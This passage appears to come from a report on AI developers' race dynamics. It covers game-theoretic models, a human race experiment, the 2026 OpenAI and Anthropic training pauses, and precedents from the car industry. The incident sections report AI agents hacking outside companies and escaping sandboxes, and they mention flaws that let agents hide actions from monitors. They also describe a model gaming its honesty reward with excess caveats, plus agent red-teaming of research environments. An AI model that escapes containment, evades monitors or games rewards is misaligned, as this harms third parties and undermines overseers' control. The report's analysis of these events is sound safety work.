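If *θ* is high, a developer with more compute isn't automatically safer. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and *θ* is 2. A developer that quadruples its compute for both then halves its odds of avoiding disaster. If those odds were 4 to 1, they fall to 2 to 1, which lowers its chance of staying safe from 80% to 67%.

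Jensen and colleagues modelled a race in which one developer had the advantage of cheaper compute. Unless *θ* was low, a modest discount made a disaster more likely. A very large discount brought the risk close to zero, because the other developers could no longer compete and the favoured one could concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that also values better AI for its own sake might use its advantage to improve performance instead.

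They also tested what happens when one developer is already better at turning compute into performance. If the tax is low, helping that developer can do more harm than helping the weaker one, because the wider gap forces the weaker developer to cut corners on safety. If the tax is moderately high, helping the stronger developer is best, because it feels less pressure to compete on performance. If the tax is higher still, it is best to help neither.

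In the model, helping a developer that takes safety only somewhat more seriously than its rival often made disaster more likely. When only the winner could cause a disaster, helping a developer that took safety much more seriously was reliably better than helping its rival. These results come from solving the model at selected values, so they are patterns rather than proofs, but they do show that widening a small lead into a large one can be dangerous.

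### Why level rivals may refuse even a small tax

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies races in which a developer's strategy doesn't depend on who is ahead. Safety precautions lower a developer's payoff in every round and slow it down. An unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out all its gains. Over time, developers copy strategies that earn more.

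When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than the gains along the way, two thresholds matter. Two safe developers share the prize, and so do two unsafe ones, who reach it *s* times as quickly but keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Both are therefore better off safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safety earns half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Cutting corners earns the whole prize or half of it, multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). Safety is the better choice only if

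*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If safe development takes 50% longer, as in Yudkowsky's 2017 estimate, *s* is 1.5. Both developers would be better off developing safely whenever the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but they tend to choose safety only when the risk exceeds 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they tend to race even though both would gain from an agreement to develop safely.

A smaller tax hardly changes the upper figure. If safe development takes 10% longer, the thresholds are 9% and 70%. Even if it takes only a moment longer, developers choose safety only when the risk is at least 67%, because whoever finishes first takes everything. So tied developers will accept a delay of a week or two only if they can finish slightly late without losing the whole prize.

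Longer races were safer in Han and colleagues' model. At a 60% risk of a setback, safe strategies did well when the gains along the way mattered more than the final prize, but unsafe ones dominated short races. In the main model, only the unsafe developer bears the setback, but the results for short races also held when its rivals shared the loss.

### A pause pays if the rival will stop too

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between zero and one and can change it at any time. Safety research, which the firms don't control, advances at a steady speed *g*. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. In this model, the alignment tax is the progress a firm gives up while it waits for safety research to catch up.

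A firm's profits rise at rate *α* with its own capability and fall at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing exactly as unattractive as the changing danger in the model. With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the results are:

- Below 0.5, racing is stable, and two level firms can't keep to the pace of safety research.
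- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above 1, restraint is stable, but it no longer pays both firms to race in all circumstances.

In the middle range, a leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will always race, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.3448 by racing throughout. Slowing down until the rival catches up and then resuming racing gives it 0.3396, about 1.5% less, so it keeps racing. With the same lead and hazard, the leader does better to slow down if the rival will also slow down once the two are level.

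If the leader holds back in this scenario, it loses its whole lead, because the rival races until it catches up. When safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing and stay ahead. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the danger is greater, and firms are more patient.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose firms learn about each other's progress only after three months, and a firm that does safety research advances at half speed. A firm that secretly races for those three months gains a month and a half of full-speed progress on its rival before the rival can respond. Firms may therefore benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased models.

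Openness can make firms slow down when they can respond to each other, because they can make their restraint conditional on what they see. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in 2013. But a setting where firms can respond is more realistic for developers that release new models every few months, so the 2013 result is a weak argument for secrecy. If the danger is low or firms doubt it, however, openness won't make them slow down.

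### Three equal labs in a takeoff

Gan models this kind of race numerically during takeoff. Three equal labs each choose a fixed share of their compute to put into capability research. In the main version, they can't put more into safety research, so being safer means progressing more slowly. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, each keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning that prize.

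Racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. This rule counts only the labs' own losses, so one that also counted everyone else's might be stricter.

The gap arises because a racing lab demands a much larger safety gain for each month of delay. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.0025, which is the cost of receiving profits a month later. A racing lab waits only if the month reduces the hazard by at least about 0.083. Of that threshold, 0.005 arises because the lab ignores the two thirds of the danger that falls on its rivals, and 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

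The contest's share of the difference in risk depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first, so that the prize no longer depends on speed, cuts the risk from 75% to 12% and closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first take full account of the danger they create, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when removed first and 20% when removed second, for an average of 44%.

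These percentages rest on assumptions rather than data. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, and then sets how much speed matters so that racing labs choose to put 50% of their compute into research. The share attributed to the contest is therefore whatever the other causes can't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the other causes explain the full 50%, because labs would put at least that much compute into research without a contest.

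In this model, going from two labs to four raises the share of compute they put into research from 11% to 95%, the most the model allows, and raises the risk from 53% to 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), where safety and speed compete for resources, reaches a related conclusion by Gan's account, which is that splitting a fixed pool of an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

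When safety research becomes more productive, labs race faster, which cancels part of the reduction in risk. In the model, a 25% gain in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace. Instead, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%.

### What a head start would change

Gan doesn't model a lab with a large lead. All three start level, and none can see that it is ahead and slow down. But the formula for the contest can be applied to a lab with a head start. If a lab is *d* months ahead of two level rivals, its chance of winning the prize is

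*e*^(0.075*d*) / (*e*^(0.075*d*) + 2)

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The last column of the table shows how much a lab would raise its expected payoff, through better odds of winning, by arriving another month sooner.

| Head start | Chance of winning the prize | Gain from one more month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 44% | 2.4% |
| 12 months | 55% | 2.1% |
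| 24 months | 75% | 1.3% |
| 36 months | 88% | 0.6% |

A six-month lead barely reduces a lab's temptation to go faster, and halving that temptation takes a lead of about two years. The rivals would also keep racing, since a lab one year behind the leader would still gain 2.3% from finishing a month sooner. The calculation uses Gan's assumptions, including that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by only about 2.5. If the first lab to finish took everything, a modest lead would make the leader much more secure, and it might be more willing to slow down.

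### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the share that the common rule would set, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If the rule applied to all three, the risk would fall to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of that reduction.

Most of the danger comes from the two labs that are still racing. When all three labs move at the same pace, each contributes a third of the total hazard, so a lab that almost stops can remove at most a third of it. If its rivals carried on as before, the risk would be about 61%.

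The rivals do slow down, cutting their research share from 50% of compute to 35%, but this lowers the risk by only about four more percentage points. With the restrained lab almost out of the contest, each rival gains slightly less from being faster, but they still compete with each other. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar fraction of what a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%. If all three do so, it falls to 52%, so one lab acting alone achieves about 30% of that reduction.

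If all three labs slowed down as promised, each would gain by speeding up, so the promise wouldn't solve the problem unless something enforced it.

A leader far ahead of everyone might be able to reduce the danger more than one of three equal labs could, since it could account for more of that danger. Gan's result therefore has little bearing on a company with a lead of several years. It is more relevant to mid-2026, when the top two developers were at most weeks apart.

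### An experiment with 172 pairs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5. An unsafe move also earned more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units of experimental money, and the players split the prize if they tied.

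Unsafe moves created a risk of losing everything, but only for players who won or tied. A player's risk was the share of rounds in which they had moved unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, two players who always moved safely would earn 59 units each. Two who always moved unsafely would average about 61 units with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with 60% and 7 with 90%. Players in all three groups still often chose unsafe moves.

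Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People didn't play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict how often they made unsafe moves. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, made unsafe moves somewhat more often than the others, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

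The finding that people who are ahead play more safely comes from exploratory analysis, which researchers do after seeing the data, and its statistical significance depends on the model used. The effect is just significant in the full model that accounts for each player's first move (*p* = 0.048), but not in the full model that leaves it out (*p* = 0.113). It is also not significant in a further model of the kind the researchers had planned in advance (*p* = 0.064).

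Even the significant result applies only when both players made a safe move in the previous round. In that case, each extra step ahead is associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe move. If the player's own last move was unsafe and the rival's was safe, each extra step ahead is instead associated with about 19% higher odds. Simpler models that ignore these combinations show no significant effect of position, though their estimates point towards leaders being less safe.

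Players in this game get ahead by making unsafe moves, so a leader is more likely to be someone who takes chances. This makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the leader's existing willingness to take risks. The rules also gave trailing players less reason to be careful, because only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. Fear of falling behind may explain their behaviour, but so may their lower chance of suffering the setback.

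The response to a rival's behaviour is much clearer. In the simpler models, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the other player had just made one, and the effect remained significant in the full models. This analysis is also exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the effect as causal, since each move depends on the whole history of the race. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

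### What this means for a lead of a few months

Together, the models and the experiment are better evidence that developers respond to their rivals than that a lead makes them careful. In all the models, competition can push developers to take more risk than they would jointly accept. Armstrong et al. and Jensen et al. also show how a large enough lead can remove that pressure. The experiment can't test this, because the gaps between its players were small and temporary.

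Theoretical models differ on the effect of a moderate lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its entire lead to improve safety, while in Jensen and colleagues' model, a moderate advantage may increase the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead may have either effect, depending on the rival. Being ahead had a weak and inconsistent effect in the experiment, which gives no good reason to prefer Armstrong and colleagues' more optimistic prediction.

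Developers are unlikely to all give up the same fraction of their lead for safety. If two companies are both six months ahead, one might slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same, while the other might not because it expects them to overtake it.

Most of these models also assume that developers judge the danger correctly and count a disaster as their own loss. Jensen and colleagues, however, tested cases in which one developer underestimates how much work safety takes. A company that doubts the danger may give up less of its lead for safety than the other models suggest.

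## Have leading AI developers paid for safety when it cost them?

Leading AI developers have given up time and sales for safety, but most of their delays have lasted only days or weeks. Several of the delays came after the companies' own models broke into other organisations' computers. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which decide what to disclose and when.

### Google and OpenAI before 2026

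Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but kept it from general use, largely because executives feared it would damage the company's reputation by inventing facts or offending people. No rival was offering the public anything similar, so Google lost few customers by waiting. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google risked losing customers if it kept waiting, and it announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later. Safety may not have been Google's only reason for waiting, since a chatbot that answers questions directly also threatens the advertising that pays for Google's search engine.

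OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer. No public model overtook GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index until the end of February 2024, about a year and a half after its training ended. OpenAI therefore spent more than a third of that period on preparation and still led for almost a year after the release. This is the best early example of a developer using a large lead for safety work. However, OpenAI couldn't have known how long its lead would last, and some of the seven months went into making GPT-4 a better product. Microsoft had also put the model into Bing about five weeks before OpenAI released it.

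OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had rivals with looser restrictions from early on, and they became more popular than it. Leike warns in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that this is "only correlation", because the products differed in several other ways. For instance, Stable Diffusion was free to download.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, since it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced a rival open-weight model, Kimi K2, in the same week, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI released its model in August, so the delay lasted weeks rather than months.

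### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. OpenAI was at most weeks ahead of or behind Anthropic at the time. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company barred frontier models from its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, until each project met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next.

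OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If the delay began when OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, it lasted about five and a half weeks. Smaller training runs continued in the meantime.

The break-in was one of two reasons OpenAI gave. The other was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the break-in, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

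By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and had judged its safeguards good enough for release. The company hadn't announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was. OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gives is for monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the work it monitors.

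The new rules didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses, which made its systems more secure in specific ways but wouldn't make a model less likely to try to escape.

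Outsiders have not confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

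OpenAI also gave up a product launch on 28 September, when it said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against the model's unauthorised behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. It also notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while their companies were under pressure over the misuse of their models.

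OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it announced the delay. Its rivals kept releasing models meanwhile. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan site's hostile account of the calls for a slowdown. Google had its own incident, disclosing in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May.

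### Anthropic's delays in 2026

Anthropic's longest delay was to the release of Mythos, then its most capable model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei cited this four-month delay to defend the company's record. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article critical of the company, quotes a post on X in which he said the delay had run from February to June and had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

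The claim is plausible, because Anthropic may have had a system as capable as GPT-5.5 Pro two months before OpenAI released that model. Releasing Mythos immediately might have given Anthropic the most capable model on the market for those two months. Its researchers could keep using Mythos, so the delay mainly cost the company sales and did little to slow its research.

Anthropic had made other sacrifices months before the summer's incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos because the model had begun to game its rewards, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For example, the model had learned to add excessive caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

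In April Anthropic began a roughly month-long freeze on changes to its training environments, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use for repair. The same month it began a company-wide security effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these moves alongside the company's response to the summer's incidents, but Anthropic says the moves began almost four months before it disclosed the first incident.

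On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident a few days later. Anthropic then stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. It also suspended outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, though some environments still needed a manual review. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI.

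### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed how a large group of agents could attack targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

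Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which takes little time. The steps that would slow a company down depended on its rivals, and Amodei argued that coordination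 would let developers take the time they needed without losing their commercial advantage.

Two months later, without waiting for anyone else, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic says it will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

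Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some but by no means all of the lost time.

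Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work. If Anthropic produced such a model every three months (an invented figure), the rule would keep the newest one out of capability research about 15% of the time, and researchers could still use its predecessor during the wait. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. This would slow Anthropic's research more than its own rule does, but its rivals would face the same delay.

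In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the steps but thinks they fall far short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. They disagree about both China and the size of the alignment tax, since Amodei thinks a year or two could achieve a great deal.

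### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies' written policies let them do less for safety if competitors are careless. Anthropic used to promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has not promised a pause if the company lacks a significant lead.

Anthropic argues that if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" (quoted by Axios) while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including if its rivals weren't making similar commitments, but many people had understood the old version as a firm promise to stop.

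Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a draft AI bill, listed the change among decisions that he thinks conflict with its image as a cautious company. The list, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also contains the remark "you can't do safety from second place". A company that fully believed this would never give up its last month of lead for safety. Amodei takes the milder view that Anthropic can still push rivals towards better practices when it isn't ahead, but less powerfully.

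The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release, so these terms may change.

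These clauses make sense for a company that can't slow its competitors down, but they weaken its promises when the race is close. Anthropic has had no clear lead since at least the summer of 2026, so its November delay went beyond what its policy required. The clauses could also reinforce each other. If a careless third company released a dangerous system, OpenAI might loosen its safeguards, and Anthropic might then see even less reason to hold back.

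### What the delays cost

The table shows how far the frontier would normally advance during each delay, at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured on its Capabilities Index. Each figure is an upper limit, because the company would have lost that much only if its research had stopped completely.

| Delay | Length | Progress at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 points |
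| OpenAI's earlier pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI's largest training run | About 38 days | 1.5 points |
| Anthropic's pretraining | At least 42 days | At least 1.6 points |

The top two models were about two points apart in early September, so a six-week standstill could have used up most of the leader's advantage. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But neither company stood still, and one company's summer pause closely followed the other's, so the pauses probably changed the gap very little.

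Neither had clearly fallen behind by early December. Both released new flagship models in November, although Google says its Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents. How much the pretraining delay set Anthropic back won't be clear until the model is released. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

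### Other reasons to slow down

A developer whose agents have just hacked another company has reasons to stop training that have little to do with catastrophic risk. It may face lawsuits, lose customers or invite regulation, and it has to find out what went wrong. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and September and Anthropic's in August all followed such incidents. These pauses are evidence that developers will stop to fix an obvious failure, but not that they would stop because of a danger that hasn't caused trouble yet.

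The Mythos delay and Anthropic's work in the spring are better evidence of foresight, though the April effort was partly self-protection. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and theft of the model's weights would give a competitor Anthropic's most valuable asset. The same security also keeps dangerous models away from criminals, so the two motives are hard to separate. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into its decisions by pressures the public can't see. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

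*Same Song, New Ticker* makes a more basic objection to the November delay: nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. The company announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, in an essay that also asked for regulation of its competitors. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had reached customers three weeks before the announcement. The article nevertheless accepts that Anthropic delayed something. In its 26 October filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors.

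In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls the company's summer pause a positive sign. She says what matters is whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however many weeks that takes. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what standard OpenAI set and whether it would have kept waiting if a rival had pulled ahead.

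Keeping a model from the public also does little to reduce the risk inside the company. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to these interviews, some of the companies' unreleased models had become more capable but harder to control, and staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced versions. Neither company had announced such a decision. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't remove its dangers and could increase them if the company uses it to build a more powerful successor.

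### Companies where only a few people want to pay

All of these delays needed the agreement of senior management. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a company where that agreement is missing. The company talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take misaligned AI seriously, though ten of its employees do. Those ten have perhaps 3% of the company's compute and little influence, so their colleagues will tolerate a safety measure only if it takes few resources and doesn't interfere with their work.

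Shlegeris thinks ten such people could still substantially reduce the risk. They could gather concrete evidence of danger to persuade their managers, make it harder for an AI system to escape, and work on a model trustworthy enough to take over some of the research. People outside the company could help by developing safety methods that the ten can easily adopt.

He finds it plausible that the company in the lead will be this careless. In that case, more careful companies further behind might do better to develop safety methods for the leader than to focus on their own models.

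Several readers thought even this scenario was too hopeful. One, drawing partly on experience at Google, argued that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone's work. The main exception he could think of was a monitor that reviews what AI systems have done inside the company after the fact, which delays no one. He also doubted that the ten people would get 3% of the compute. They would make up 1% of a staff of 1,000 researchers, and he guessed that they would get about 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other research. Another reader added that the ten might not find out what was going on, since management could restrict information or run its most advanced project with a small trusted group.

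OpenAI's pauses in 2026 interrupted the work of whole research teams, so these ten people could never have imposed them. OpenAI's researchers evidently had more influence than the ten, because their concerns helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But such influence depends on who stays, and by August, according to Axios, OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety or on the company's mission.

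## When have market leaders in other industries paid for safety?

Market leaders in other industries have paid for safety mainly when they expected to profit from it. General Motors resisted safety rules while it led the US car market, whereas Volvo, a far smaller company, let every carmaker use its new seat belt for free. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, opposed limits on them for 12 years, until it saw that it could profit from selling substitutes. When a new Airbus model threatened its sales, Boeing played down a new flight-control system in its 737 MAX, partly to avoid the cost of retraining pilots.

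These four cases have known outcomes, unlike the AI companies' recent delays. Studies of airlines and vehicle-testing stations offer some evidence of what companies usually do, which these cases can't show.

### General Motors before 1966

GM sold roughly half of all new cars in the US in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and no rival was close. If a comfortable lead were enough to make a company spend on safety, GM should have been among the first. Road accidents killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), a history of the Senate car safety hearings that began in 1965. Carmakers had long blamed drivers and road conditions, and the states, which then made the laws on vehicle safety, had accepted this explanation.

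In July 1965, GM's chairman, Frederic Donner, and its president, James Roche, presented statements titled *General Motors contributions to automotive safety* (1965) at a Senate hearing. Senator Robert Kennedy asked Donner about a Cornell University survey that compared GM's door hinges unfavorably with other designs. Time reported that none of the top GM executives at the hearing had seen it. This suggests that GM's leaders had probably never considered whether better hinges were worth the cost, rather than having decided that they were too expensive.

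The campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* that November. Its first chapter was about the Corvair, a compact GM car that was prone to spins and rollovers, according to The Pop History Dig. GM hired private detectives to follow Nader, and Roche had to apologise to the Senate for it in March 1966. The scandal turned the book into a bestseller.

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that year with no votes against it. The law banned the sale of cars that didn't meet federal standards, let inspectors into factories and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects. The standards that followed included lap-and-shoulder belts, dual braking systems and collapsible steering columns. While Congress was debating the law, Time expected fines of $1,000 per violation for American manufacturers and the seizure of foreign cars that fell short, so importers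 couldn't undercut companies that complied. GM also asked its dealers during the debate to call back 1.5 million cars to fix faulty parts.

The Center for Auto Safety credits the new laws with saving more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. The group campaigns for such laws, so its estimate may be high, but even a small fraction of that number would be a large benefit from equipment that carmakers could have fitted earlier.

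GM could have afforded that equipment more easily than any of its competitors, but its managers saw no reason to give up any of its very large lead for safety. Robert Lutz, a GM executive during the hearings, disliked Nader and his book, but conceded 50 years later that "there was definitely a role for government in auto safety".

### Volvo's free patent

In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a seat belt that held both the chest and the hips and was anchored low beside the seat. Most earlier belts crossed only one or the other. Volvo fitted the new belt as standard in the front seats of two models, the PV544 and the Amazon, starting in the Nordic countries. It also let anyone use the design for free, under what a press release copied by the Volvo Owners Club calls an "open patent".

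Volvo gave up royalties and paid for a belt in every car, though no reliable figure exists for either amount. The royalties may have been worth less than the usual story implies. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* reports that the office was unsure whether to grant the patent, because another type of three-point belt already existed. A rival that didn't want to pay Volvo might have challenged the patent or adapted the older design.

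The seat belt also established Volvo as a leader in safety technology, according to Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962*. A customer in a showroom can see a seat belt and try it on, so Volvo could earn a reputation from it even after other companies copied it.

Other carmakers and their customers were slow to follow even after the design became free to use, so royalties were never the main obstacle. Lap-and-shoulder belts entered US federal standards several years later, only after the 1966 Act. According to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, by the German patent office (DPMA), people in Germany took a long time to be persuaded to wear belts, and three-point belts became compulsory on every seat only in July 2004.

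Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* attributes more than a million saved lives to the company's decision to waive its patent rights on the three-point seat belt. That estimate is hard to accept as it stands, because although the belt may well have saved that many, governments would probably have required it even if carmakers had needed to pay a small fee.

Volvo made safety cheaper for everyone, as an AI company does when it publishes a method for aligning models. It didn't delay a product or let a rival catch up. That is easier for a company than giving up part of a lead, so the case is weaker evidence that leaders will make that sacrifice.

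### DuPont and the ozone layer

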